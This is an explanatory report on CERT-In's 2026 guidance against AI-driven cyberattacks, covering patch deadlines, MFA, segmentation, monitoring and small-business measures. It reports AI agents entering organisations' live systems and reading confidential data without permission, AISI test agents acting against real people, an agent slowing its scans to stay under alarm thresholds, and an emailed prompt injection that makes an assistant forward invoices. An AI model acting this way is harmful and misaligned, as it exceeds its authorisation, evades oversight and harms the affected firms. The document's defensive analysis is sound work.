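The decline came even though organisations fixed more vulnerabilities. Security Point Break (2026) reports that they proactively fixed 63.7 million instances (an instance is one flaw on one machine) in 2025, about 30% more than in the previous year. But the total number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Verizon's researchers compared this to a treadmill that keeps speeding up, according to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied more than a billion anonymised patching records for the analysis and sells tools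 for managing vulnerabilities.

### Too many flaws to fix at once

The number of known flaws has grown much faster since then. The French technology site Clubic reported that by mid-November 2026, researchers and software makers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI.

Attackers use few of the flaws that are published. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 flaws out of 100,000. Many of the newly exploited flaws date from earlier years, so attackers have so far used an even smaller share of the flaws published in 2026. The ratio has fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number of exploited ones.

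Exploitation is also rare among flaws that researchers found with AI. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped. The low rate partly reflects a benefit of this kind of discovery, since researchers who report a flaw privately give the software's maker time to write a patch before attackers learn of it. The rate is weaker evidence of what will happen when attackers use AI to search for flaws themselves.

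Finding flaws has also become much faster than fixing them. Garrity could link only 126 of the 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing to published CVE records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, by November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers with no security team. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames such backlogs for the closure of bug-reporting programmes, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. Customers cannot install a patch before someone writes it, so a 24-hour rule cannot eliminate all of the delay.

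### Deciding what to patch first

Many firms still rank flaws by severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CERT-In's June guidelines classify scores of 9.0 and above as critical and those from 7.0 to 8.9 as high. The score describes how bad an attack could be but is a poor guide to whether one will happen.

The Blueprint recommends two further criteria: whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, and its score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. CERT-In also tells organisations to consider how important the affected system is to the business.

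Suppose the online shop has two unpatched flaws. One has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.3%, and it affects a test machine inside the office. The other has a CVSS score of 8.1 and an EPSS probability of 40%, and it affects the payment page. If the shop ranked them by severity alone, it would fix the test machine first, even though attackers are over 100 times more likely to exploit the flaw on the payment page, which is also a more valuable system.

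Both criteria have gaps. A flaw enters the KEV catalogue only after attackers have used it, and CISA misses some attacks. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its canaries, vulnerable machines that it puts online to attract them. Garrity reports that CISA had added only 12 of these flaws to its catalogue. VulnCheck sells exploit data and has an interest in the comparison, but its canaries provide direct evidence of attacks. EPSS can flag a flaw before the first attack, but it is trained on past attacks. If AI makes difficult flaws easier to exploit, EPSS's predictions may be too low until enough new attacks have occurred.

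Ranking flaws makes the shortest deadlines look more feasible. The median organisation in the DBIR had 16 KEV flaws to deal with, up from 11 a year earlier. That is about one emergency every three weeks, which a prepared team could handle. Treating every critical flaw this way would create far more emergencies, most of them over flaws that attackers never exploit.

### The Blueprint's deadlines

In May CERT-In replaced the single 24-hour target with a graded table.

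| Type of finding | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Known exploited flaw on internet-facing and "crown-jewel" (most valuable) systems | Contain at once; patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 12 hours "where feasible" |
| Critical flaw on a system exposed to the outside | Patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 1 day |
| Known exploited flaw on internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 1 day, unless the organisation has put other protective controls in place and documented them |
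| Critical flaw on high-value internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 3 days |
| High-severity flaw | Patch or mitigate within 5 days, depending on its risk priority |
| No patch available | Use temporary measures until a fix exists: isolation, restricted access, filtering of web and API traffic, closer monitoring, or switching off the affected feature |

CERT-In calls these timelines "indicative". But The Hacker News (2026) reported that the agency was "requiring" organisations to patch within 12 hours, though the article included the qualification about feasibility.

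The table is stricter than the April advisory for flaws that attackers are already using, but more lenient for critical flaws on internal systems, which firms now have three days to address. In every row, firms can meet the deadline by mitigating the flaw instead of patching it. This makes the deadlines more realistic, because a firm that takes a vulnerable server off the internet within 12 hours has met the target even if it installs the patch a week later.

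CERT-In does not say when its patching deadlines start. The Hacker News counts the 12 hours from when someone flags the vulnerability, which could be days after the patch is released. "Internet-facing and crown-jewel systems" could mean systems that are either or only those that are both. A critical flaw on an ordinary office computer does not clearly belong in any row, although a firm could reasonably treat it like a high-severity flaw.

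### Deadlines in other countries

The United States revised its own deadlines two weeks later. On 10 June, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gave federal civilian agencies a binding order to set patching deadlines by asking four questions about each flaw:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control of the system?

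Under CISA's BOD 26-04, four yes-or-no questions with 16 possible combinations of answers determine how quickly agencies must patch a flaw. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* lists the deadlines: three days with a forensic check, three days, 14 days, 60 days, and the next system upgrade. In the most dangerous cases, agencies must look for signs that an attacker got in before the patch. Indian firms would benefit from copying this check, since nearly a quarter of exploited flaws are exploited on or before the day they are published.

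The agencies had 180 days to prepare, so the deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the American government, chose the same date for its suppliers. CISA publishes its own answers to all but the first question. However, Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* points out that CISA's ratings covered only 45.8% of CVE records when the order came out, so agencies had to assess the rest themselves.

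The November 2023 edition of Australia's Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures, was already stricter than the American order in one respect, giving organisations 48 hours to patch internet-facing services if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists, and two weeks otherwise. Britain is the most lenient. The April 2025 requirements for Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic security, allowed 14 days to patch critical and high-risk flaws.

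| Country | Shortest deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| India (Blueprint) | 12 hours, where feasible | Known exploited flaws on the most exposed and valuable systems |
| Australia (Essential Eight) | 48 hours | Critical or already exploitable flaws in internet-facing services |
| United States (BOD 26-04) | 3 days | The most dangerous combinations of the four factors |
| Britain (Cyber Essentials) | 14 days | Critical and high-risk flaws |

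The Indian and American approaches differ most over less dangerous flaws. CISA lets agencies leave some of them until the next upgrade, and says this is to free staff for the urgent ones. CERT-In expects action on high-severity flaws within five days, though it allows them to be prioritized by risk. Because attackers use so few flaws, the American order makes better use of limited staff, but the Indian table better protects against the few they exploit immediately.

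### Objections to patching so fast

The most common objection is that a rushed patch can do more damage than an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The usual answer is a staged rollout. The online shop could patch two of its 40 servers, watch them for an hour or two, then patch ten more and finally the rest. If the patch crashed the first two servers, the other 38 would keep the shop open. The last servers would remain exposed for a few more hours, but that is a small risk compared with a complete outage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) recommends staggered patching for network devices, and CERT-In asks makers to supply testing guidance and rollback procedures, which let a customer return to the old version.

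Staged rollouts help less in factories, power plants and other places where computers control physical equipment. A plant may be able to restart a controller only during planned maintenance, and a bad update could injure someone. CERT-In allows for this in its June guidelines for product makers. For critical flaws that attackers could probably exploit with AI, it expects an emergency patch for ordinary IT products but allows 7 to 15 days for industrial ones. For other critical flaws that researchers report, it allows 5 days for IT products and 15 to 30 days for industrial ones. An industrial operator may therefore wait weeks for a patch and longer for a chance to install it. Until then, the operator can isolate the equipment from the internet and the office network and restrict who can connect to it. Complete isolation protects well, but many plants leave a remote connection open for the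 equipment's maker.

If isolation would stop the business, a firm can temporarily block the attack instead, which is known as virtual patching. The shop's web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the server, could reject any request that resembles the PHP exploit. Technicians can add such a rule in minutes and remove it as easily if it blocks real customers. The flaw remains, though, and an attacker who rewrites the request may get past the rule. AI models are good at producing such variations, so a virtual patch is safest when used for only hours or days and should not delay the real one.

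Attackers can also hide malicious code in an update. In 2020 up to 18,000 customers of the American software company SolarWinds installed an update containing a backdoor inserted by Russian spies. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, so checking signatures would not have exposed it. Waiting a few days before installing an update gives others time to discover tampering, though it would not have helped with the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates for a few days and install urgent security patches at once, starting with a few machines. Attackers could present a malicious update as an urgent fix to avoid the delay, so firms should confirm the announcement through a second source such as CERT-In.

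Staffing is the hardest objection to answer, because a 24-hour deadline includes nights, weekends and holidays, and someone must be available to judge the alert, test the patch and undo it if it fails. Automatic updates solve much of the problem for laptops and phones, and cloud providers patch the systems they run. The remaining work involves custom software and older servers, where an update is most likely to break something and few people understand the system. A firm with two technicians cannot keep one of them on call every night for long. It can instead reserve the 12-hour and 24-hour targets for its few internet-facing systems, and decide in advance which of those systems it is willing to switch off until morning.

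## Reducing exposure, containing intruders and detecting them

No patch exists for a zero-day, and few firms install all available patches within a day. The rest of CERT-In's advice to organisations is therefore about limiting what attackers can reach before a patch is in place, limiting how far they get after breaking in, and detecting them sooner.

### Taking systems off the public internet

CERT-In told companies to disable unnecessary ports and protocols, as well as take systems off the public internet, according to Business Standard. A port is a numbered channel on which a program waits for connections. Attackers scanning from outside can find only the ports that respond to them. The online shop needs one open port for its customers. If its database also accepts connections from the whole internet on another port, an attacker can guess the database's password or try an exploit on it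 without going through the website. A firewall rule that closes the second port prevents both. It also protects against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which patches can't do.

Technicians build the inventory that CERT-In asked for by scanning the firm's internet addresses from outside and comparing the results with a list of what should be there. The scan misses anything they don't know to look for, such as a test server that a developer rented from a cloud provider and forgot. An attacker can get in through a single missed system even if the firm has secured all the others.

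*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) tested an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 against simulated networks, sometimes with a second AI agent defending them. One network had 30 machines, including ten web servers with the same flaw. Without a defender, the attacker captured 20 of the 30 hidden pieces of text that marked its progress. When an agent defended one of the web servers, the attacker entered through the other nine and still captured 18. The paper reports that the defender prevented 40% of the captures, but that figure includes ten items that the attacker didn't reach even without a defender, so the defender reduced captures by only two.

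Old VPN appliances need separate treatment because they must be reachable from the internet for staff to connect from home. Anyone who takes control of one is already partly inside the network. CERT-In called older models "particularly attractive to automated tools" and told firms to harden or replace them. In Verizon's 2025 breach report, VPNs and other devices at the network's edge were the target in 22% of the breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 3% a year earlier.

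Replacing the appliance solves only part of the problem. Voice&Data's *The VPN break-in* describes attacks in July 2024 in which the Qilin ransomware group used stolen credentials on a VPN portal without MFA. A new appliance with the same login would have been just as vulnerable. That November, by contrast, D-Link told customers to replace VPN routers it no longer supported because a newly discovered flaw let attackers run code on them without logging in, so changing passwords would not have helped.

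### MFA and stolen sessions

MFA interrupts an attack when the intruder tries to use a stolen password to get in or move to another system. Logins are a common target. In Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026), a manager at the security company Kaspersky says valid accounts, public-facing applications and trusted relationships were the entry point in over 80% of the attacks the company investigated in 2025. The figure combines all three routes, so it does not show how many of those attacks MFA could have stopped.

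Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2% across the company's business accounts, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Google researchers, who also studied their company's own users, found in 2019 that the type of second proof matters a great deal when an attacker targets a particular person.

| Second proof of identity | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
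|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% |

AI lets criminals run targeted attacks for little more than bulk ones cost. A firm that relies on text messages should therefore expect protection nearer 76% than 96%. Both studies predate the current AI models, and both companies sell or provide the login systems they studied, but the ranking of the three methods also has a technical explanation.

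A fraudster can build a fake login page that immediately passes whatever the victim types to the real site. When the victim enters a password and the code from a text message, the real site accepts them and issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. The fraudster captures the token and can use the account without facing another MFA prompt. A security key prevents this because it works only at the real site's address. Zee Business mentions that CERT-In advises verifying identity through hardware, which probably refers to such keys.

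Even a security key cannot stop malware on the victim's laptop from copying the session token after the user logs in. A firm can limit the damage by making sessions expire quickly, tying them to one device, and asking for the second proof again before a payment or password change. Frequent prompts annoy staff, who may get so used to approving them that they approve an attacker's too.

MFA also doesn't protect logins by programs. When the shop's website sends a refund request to the payment provider, it identifies itself with a digital key, and no person is there to confirm the login. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials in this way when they broke into Hugging Face. A firm has to rely on finding and replacing a leaked key, and on having given it few rights to begin with.

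### Least privilege and Zero Trust

Least privilege means that each person and program has only the access that its work requires. *Government issues advisory against AI-driven cyber attacks for MSMEs, organisations and individuals* (Shubham, 2026) lists limiting access by necessity among CERT-In's recommendations. This makes privilege escalation and data theft harder. If the shop's web server may add orders and look up prices but may not export the customer list, an intruder who takes over the server cannot simply export it either.

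Excess permissions usually build up gradually. An employee changes jobs and keeps the old permissions, or a technician gives a program full access because a narrower set caused an error. People rarely review thousands of such permissions, but an AI agent can list them all and look for a chain that leads to an administrator's account. Defenders can run the same search, which is one of the better uses of AI for defense.

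In its June guidelines for suppliers, CERT-In recommended giving administrators their special rights only when they need them and only for a limited time. If an administrator needs those rights for two hours on two days a week, someone who stole the account could use them for four hours a week instead of 168, about 98% less. The thief could still wait for those hours or request the rights in the administrator's name, so someone else should have to approve the request.

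Zero Trust extends this to every connection. On a traditional network, an employee who has logged in through the VPN can often reach any internal system. Under Zero Trust, a control system checks who is making each request, which device they are using, whether the device is up to date, and whether this person may use this application. An accountant can open only the accounting program. An intruder with the accountant's password and session would have the same limit, and might be refused access to that program on an unfamiliar laptop.

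The design cannot stop an intruder who uses an approved device to do something its owner is allowed to do. It also concentrates risk, since whoever controls the system that decides access can let anyone in. Many older programs do not support the design because they were written to trust any machine on the internal network. A firm can place a checking service in front of these programs, but it must then make sure that nobody can bypass the service.

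### Segmenting a network of 100 machines

Segmentation limits lateral movement. In a flat network of 100 machines, an intruder on one machine can try to reach the other 99. If firewalls divide the network into ten isolated segments of ten machines, the intruder can try to reach only the other nine in the same segment.

| Network of 100 machines | Others within direct reach | Chance of taking over at least one |
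|---|---|---|
| Flat | 99 | 99% |
| Ten isolated segments of ten | 9 | 37% |

Shared administrator accounts can undo most of this. If one administrator password works on every machine, an intruder who finds it no longer depends on the 5% chance and can take over all 9 neighbours. If the firewalls also let administrators connect from any segment to any other, as many firms do for convenience, the intruder can again reach all 99 other machines. Restricting those connections to a single management server helps, but an intruder who takes over that server can still reach all 99 others. The firm limits the intruder to 9 machines again only if each segment has its own administrator accounts, with different passwords, and no machine stores credentials for another segment.

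The experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues shows both effects on one network. The attacker broke into the ten web servers and found login keys there that opened ten employees' machines. The same default password then gave it full control of those machines. It never reached the ten databases because it didn't find the connection to the separate part of the network that held them, though it had only an hour to look. On a smaller network in the same study, stolen keys and default passwords gave the attacker full control of all four databases.

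Real segments are never completely isolated, because machines in different segments need to communicate. The shop's web servers must reach the order database, and an intruder on a web server can use the same connection. Over the years, technicians add exceptions for a new supplier or a temporary project and forget to remove them. A misconfigured router had a similar effect in AISI's Zero Energy network. The Blueprint therefore includes segment checks in penetration testing, in which hired testers try to cross the boundaries.

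CERT-In also recommended microsegmentation, which draws a boundary around each machine or application. An intruder on one machine can then reach only the others that machine needs for its work. Microsegmentation is difficult because it requires many rules. Ten segments have 90 possible directions of traffic between them, and a technician could decide on each in a few days, but a hundred separate machines have 9,900. Firms use software that monitors normal traffic for a few weeks and proposes the rules. This works well unless an intruder is already present and the software records the intruder's connections as normal.

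### Watching for scans and unusual access

The controls so far leave some routes open, so CERT-In also told organisations to configure their systems to flag unusual activity, according to Dhanam's *AI cyber threat alert*. Monitoring software collects records from servers, laptops and firewalls in one place and applies rules to them. A typical rule raises an alarm when one machine contacts more than 20 others within a minute, which few machines do in normal work. This rule can catch an intruder who is still exploring the network, before any data has left it.

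An agent can avoid this rule by slowing down. At one machine a minute, it would need 99 minutes to try every other machine in the flat network and would never trigger the alarm. That delay is small for a person who planned to spend a week on the attack, but it removes some of the agent's speed advantage. In the segmented network, the agent has only 9 legitimate neighbours, so it would never reach the threshold of 20. The firm should look there for connections that the firewalls block, because a web server has no reason to contact the payroll system even once.

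False alarms make monitoring expensive. Suppose the shop's systems record a million events a day and the rules wrongly flag one in a thousand. The staff then have 1,000 false alarms to examine each day. At five minutes each, that is 83 hours of work, enough for ten people. Most firms have far fewer analysts, so they raise the thresholds or stop reading some of the alarms, which makes a patient intruder easier to miss.

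In October 2026 CERT-In made its monitoring advice more specific. According to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), it asked firms to check API traffic for anomalies second by second and to raise an alert on bursts of probing, bulk reading of data and automated registrations. These rules suit an agent that works at machine speed, but are weaker against one that logs in with a genuine key and reads records at an ordinary pace. Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis, which sells security products, told Business Standard in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) that such access triggers no alarms. A manager at Trellix, a competitor, advised buyers of AI-based defences to demand concrete evidence that the product can recognise misuse of a valid credential, which is good advice despite the company's commercial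 interest.

AI agents do leave traces. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of agents used for simulated attacks, found repeated use of Windows' command tools, attempts to read credentials stored in memory, and logins with stolen password hashes (scrambled passwords that some Windows systems accept in place of the real ones). Standard monitoring products already look for all of these. The study did not measure how often the products would have raised an alarm, and lists this as the next step.

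### AI agents against defended networks

No one responded to the attack on AISI's networks, and the sensors in Booz Allen's test only recorded the attack there. The experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues included a defending agent that read logs and network traffic at intervals and could respond by adding firewall rules, stopping suspicious processes, changing passwords, isolating machines or setting up decoys.

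On the study's two simpler networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured nothing in an hour when every machine had its own defending agent, or when one agent had administrator access to all of them. The single agent on the 30-machine network cost $1.31 to run. However, the defenders on that network had blocked all incoming connections, so legitimate users couldn't reach any server either. The study counted captured items without subtracting anything for lost service, so the result overstates how well the defenders did.

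The researchers then used two more realistic networks from the company CYBER RANGES. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an agent did. In a company network of about 20 machines, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%, which still left the attacker with several. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and all the administrator passwords. A real firm should also have the map and passwords, though many have no accurate map. The attacking model was also much less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, so a firm facing a current model should expect worse results.

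In *BlueSTAR*, published in September, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) point out that raw logs arrive faster than language models can read them and that a model acting without limits can itself disrupt the business. Their system uses fixed rules to contain familiar attacks immediately and passes only the unclear cases to a model. They tested it on two live networks that combined office computers with industrial equipment, using seven attack sequences based on real techniques. It defended against stolen credentials, repeated break-ins and several attackers at the same time. However, seven prepared sequences are a small sample, and an attacker who knew how the system worked might use one that wasn't tested.

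These tests suggest that an active defender helps more than another layer of passive protection, if it covers the whole network and someone has decided beforehand which services it may switch off. The Blueprint similarly recommends automation with human approval for critical actions. Waiting for approval slows the response, so a firm could let the software isolate an employee's laptop on its own but require a person's approval before it disconnects the payment system.

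### Backups and several attacks at once

Backups limit the damage if an intruder gets as far as encrypting or deleting data. CERT-In recommended the 3-2-1 rule: three copies of the data, on two different types of storage, with one copy kept somewhere else. The rule was designed to protect against fires and broken disks, but an intruder with administrator rights can often delete the backups too, and ransomware groups commonly do this before they encrypt anything. The Blueprint therefore adds immutable backups, which nobody can change or delete for a set period, and separate infrastructure to hold them.

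It also tells organisations to test whether they can restore the data. One reason is that restoring can take days. If the shop has 50 terabytes of data and a connection that carries one gigabit per second, copying everything back takes at least 111 hours, more than four and a half days. If it learns this before an attack, it can plan to restore the order system first and the old product photographs last. A firm that learns it during an attack may decide to pay the ransom even though its backups are intact. Another reason to test is that an intruder may have been inside for weeks. Last night's copy would then contain the intruder's hidden access, so the firm needs older copies and a way to check them.

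Backups do not protect against data theft. A criminal who has copied a shop's customer list can threaten to publish it even if the shop can restore its own copy.

CERT-In also asked for response plans that can handle several attacks at the same time. AI agents make simultaneous attacks more likely, since one operator can direct many agents against different parts of a firm, or have one flood the website with traffic to keep the technicians busy while another empties an account. Khaitan & Co expects many existing plans to fall short, because they are typically written for a single incident, allow days for the response and bring in the lawyers afterwards. The law firm recommends naming technical, legal and regulatory contacts in advance and signing contracts that let outside investigators start immediately. It offers such services itself, but a manager can easily check for the gap it describes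 by asking who would lead the response to a second incident if the first had already taken up the whole team.

Outside investigators may be unavailable when a firm needs them, even if it has a contract. An attack that spreads through a common supplier hits many firms on the same day, and all of them call the same few investigators. A firm should find out how many customers its investigators have promised to serve at once. It should also practise working without them for the first day, including deciding which systems to save and which to switch off.

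### Restricting traffic to AI services

CERT-In also told companies to "monitor and restrict" all outbound traffic to known AI services, a newer measure than the others on its list. Business Standard says the purpose is to curb the "sanctioned use" of these tools, which must be a mistake for unsanctioned use.

The measure mainly prevents leaks. A programmer who cannot find a bug might paste the shop's payment code, including the key in it, into a public chatbot. Another company then holds the key, and the shop cannot control how long that company keeps it or who can read it. A block on the office network stops this on that network, but the programmer can still reach the chatbot by phone. Staff who want an AI tool will often find one, so an approved service with a suitable contract may prevent more leaks than a ban.

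Blocking AI services can also cut off malware that sends what it finds to an AI model and waits for instructions. Attackers can easily get around this by routing the traffic through their own server, which isn't on any list of AI services. In many attacks, the victim's network carries no AI traffic to block, because the agent runs on the attacker's computers and sends only ordinary commands into the network.

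A stricter policy blocks all outgoing connections from a server except those it needs. The shop's database doesn't need to contact any outside address, whether that address belongs to an AI company or to a thief collecting stolen data. Monitoring outgoing traffic can be useful even when nothing blocks it. By monitoring outbound data transfers, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The agents had taken 19 such actions by the time AISI discovered the activity, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of that discovery.

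Blocking every AI service would stop a firm from using AI to defend itself, without restricting its attackers. Over two weeks, AISI had several frontier models search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found one in its cloud systems that nobody had noticed and that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also identifies uses for AI in detecting, investigating and automatically responding to threats.

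CERT-In does not appear to want that. A month after the advisory, it recommended AI-assisted monitoring in the Blueprint, along with limits on uploading sensitive information to public AI platforms. A firm can follow both documents by allowing an approved service from a few named machines and accounts and blocking the others. Those machines need close protection, because a security tool that can read every log is valuable to an intruder.

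A firm could also run a smaller model on its own computers to keep its data in-house. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this with alias2-mini, which protected the two simpler networks as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did. In the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus but failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as when there was no defender. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes alias2-mini, so the failure they report is more credible than the favorable results.

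### What CERT-In found in October

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In published a "critical" advisory titled "AI Agents as Attack Vectors" (CIAD-2026-0049), after AI companies told it that their models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during testing and read confidential records. CERT-In had separately found criminals using free AI attack tools against Indian firms. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* lists the weaknesses behind the incidents: passwords and keys left in code, forgotten APIs, cloud accounts with excessive permissions, unpatched software, and control panels open to the internet, some without MFA. Mint and NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* report that none of the organisations entered by the AI companies' models noticed it themselves, though Business Standard says "most" did not. In July,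 Anthropic reported that two of three unnamed organisations its models had hacked had not detected the activity.

The findings support the April advice, since fewer exposed systems, tighter permissions and MFA would have closed many of these routes. The Australian Government also considers consistent use of the fundamentals its most effective defence against frontier AI. But the findings also show that advice alone achieves little. Mondaq's *CERT-In Issues Advisory For All Industries To Safeguard Business Operations* records that CERT-In had already asked industry in 2025 for MFA, scans for open ports, the removal of unused systems and Zero Trust, yet firms were still leaving the same gaps more than a year later. The number of such firms is unknown because CERT-In described only those that intruders had entered. Some of the break-ins may also have happened before April. The April list gave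 less attention to keys left in code, and Hindustan Times includes searching for them among the measures that CERT-In added in October. Firms that closed only some of the gaps gained little time, since the criminals attacked them again within days and on a larger scale.

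## What small businesses are asked to do

According to Zee Business, CERT-In gave micro, small and medium enterprises their own list because they have fewer resources than large organisations. A firm without security staff can't review its logs every day or patch a server at night. But it uses much of the same software as a large company and is vulnerable to the same attacks.

### Which firms the advice covers

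Indian law classifies firms by investment in plant and machinery and by annual turnover. Aviation & Defence Universe reproduces the limits that have applied since April 2025.

| Category | Investment up to | Turnover up to |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | ₹25 million | ₹100 million |
| Small | ₹250 million | ₹1 billion |
| Medium | ₹1.25 billion | ₹5 billion |

Parliament added this two-part test to the MSME Act in August 2026. The Press Information Bureau's *The Micro, Small and Medium Enterprises Development (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) reports 91.6 million registered MSMEs and more than 400 million people employed in the sector, or about four per firm.

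Other official job figures differ. IANS (2026) reported that the 78.3 million firms registered by March had recorded 345 million jobs. News Arena India gives only 80.4 million jobs for the financial year 2025–26, probably because it counts just the firms that registered that year. Registration is voluntary. By December 2025, about 29 million of the 73 million registered firms had signed up through a separate platform for informal micro-enterprises. Many of these probably have no computer system beyond a phone, so CERT-In's advice to individuals suits them better than its advice to MSMEs.

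Automation makes small firms worth attacking because each attack takes little effort. A scan for one outdated shop plug-in can find any website that runs it, however small the business. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns small businesses that hackers may use AI to find and exploit flaws quickly, especially in websites, and to attack many victims at once.

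### CERT-In's list for MSMEs

The press accounts together give six main measures:

1. Turn on automatic updates for operating systems, browsers and applications.
2. Require MFA.
3. Use managed security services, meaning outside companies that monitor a customer's systems and respond to attacks.
4. Keep secure backups.
5. Train employees regularly.
6. Keep unverified AI tools out of production systems, the ones that run the live business.

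The Indian Express' *CERT-In outlines safeguards for Indian orgs, MSMEs amid Mythos AI cybersecurity risk* and ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Indian Organisations, MSMEs, And Individuals Of AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) both include updates, MFA, training and the warning about AI tools in the advice to MSMEs. Zee Business and Shubham's article list managed services. Shubham's article also lists backups for MSMEs, while Zee Business mentions them only in the general advice.

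Some accounts give a more demanding list. KNN India's *CERT-In Flags Rising AI-Driven Cyber Threats, Warns MSMEs At Risk* (2026) includes threat detection tools, continuous network monitoring and detailed logs. Business Standard's *Cert-In warns of Claude Mythos disruptions, issues guidelines for companies* reports that MSMEs should train their internal security teams, though few MSMEs have such teams. These reporters probably merged the advice for MSMEs with the advice for organisations, since several other accounts describe the MSME measures as cheap. Khaitan & Co adds secure configurations and prompt escalation of suspicious activity, both feasible for a small firm.

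Managed services are on the list because monitoring takes more people than a small firm can spare. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times requires four employees working 48-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays. An outside provider can divide that cost among many customers.

The warning about AI tools is harder to apply. If an employee connects an AI assistant to the company mailbox to draft replies, the firm risks leaking data to the assistant's maker. A stranger could also hide instructions in an email, and the assistant might follow them and forward the firm's invoices. A small firm has no practical way to test for this, and the press accounts do not report how CERT-In expects a firm to verify a tool. A cautious owner could try the assistant on invented data first and never allow it to send messages or make payments on its own.

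### The 15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls

CERT-In's earlier guide for the same firms, *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises (MSMEs)*, dated 1 September 2025, is longer and contains 45 recommendations under 15 headings.

| Subject | April advisory | 15 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Automatic | Regular patches, including for firmware; following notices from manufacturers and CERT-In |
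| Logins | MFA | MFA for critical systems, administrators and remote access; a temporary lock after 3 to 5 failed attempts; access reviews every quarter |
| Backups | Secure backups | Encrypted copies kept offsite and offline; periodic tests of restoring them |
| Training | Regular | At least twice a year |
| Outside companies | Managed security services | Checks on every supplier; an independent vulnerability assessment every year |
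| AI tools | No unverified tools in production | Not covered |

The controls also include measures missing from the April list. Firms should keep an inventory of their equipment and data, avoid pirated software, write an incident response plan and name one person as the contact for CERT-In. They should also set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three standards that help receiving mail servers recognise messages forged in a firm's name. This protects customers from fake invoices, but it doesn't stop a fraudster who registers a similar-looking address.

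Some of the recommendations are excessive for a small firm. The guide suggests security guards, electronic badges and biometric access for server rooms, which a firm that keeps everything in the cloud does not have. CERT-In says the controls can help firms choose where to start, but it does not rank the 45 recommendations. An owner with little time would get more help from the shorter April list.

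Audits are optional under the guide, which says that MSMEs "may" have a baseline audit at least once a year by an auditor on CERT-In's approved list and may also assess themselves. Deccan Chronicle's *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls to Secure MSMEs* correctly describes the audit as a recommendation. The guide calls the 15 controls a recommended minimum, though two of the items, reporting incidents within six hours and keeping logs for 180 days, repeat binding rules from the 2022 Directions. xIoTz's *CERT-In MSME Compliance Checklist* (2026), however, lists all 15 controls among "enforceable legal obligations". xIoTz is a security company, and CERT-In thanks one of its experts for helping with the guide.

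### What surveys show about small firms

Joshi (2025), who heads the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity centre, writes in *Securing the backbone* that most Indian MSMEs are below the "cyber poverty line", without the staff, budget or training for even basic protections such as MFA. The claim is plausible for firms with four workers, but Joshi cites no survey, and existing surveys mostly cover larger or better-equipped firms.

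Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in India 2026* (2026) draws on 240 Indian respondents to a survey that the security company commissioned. All were IT or security leaders at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. The survey therefore cannot show how common such attacks are, and it leaves out nearly all small firms.

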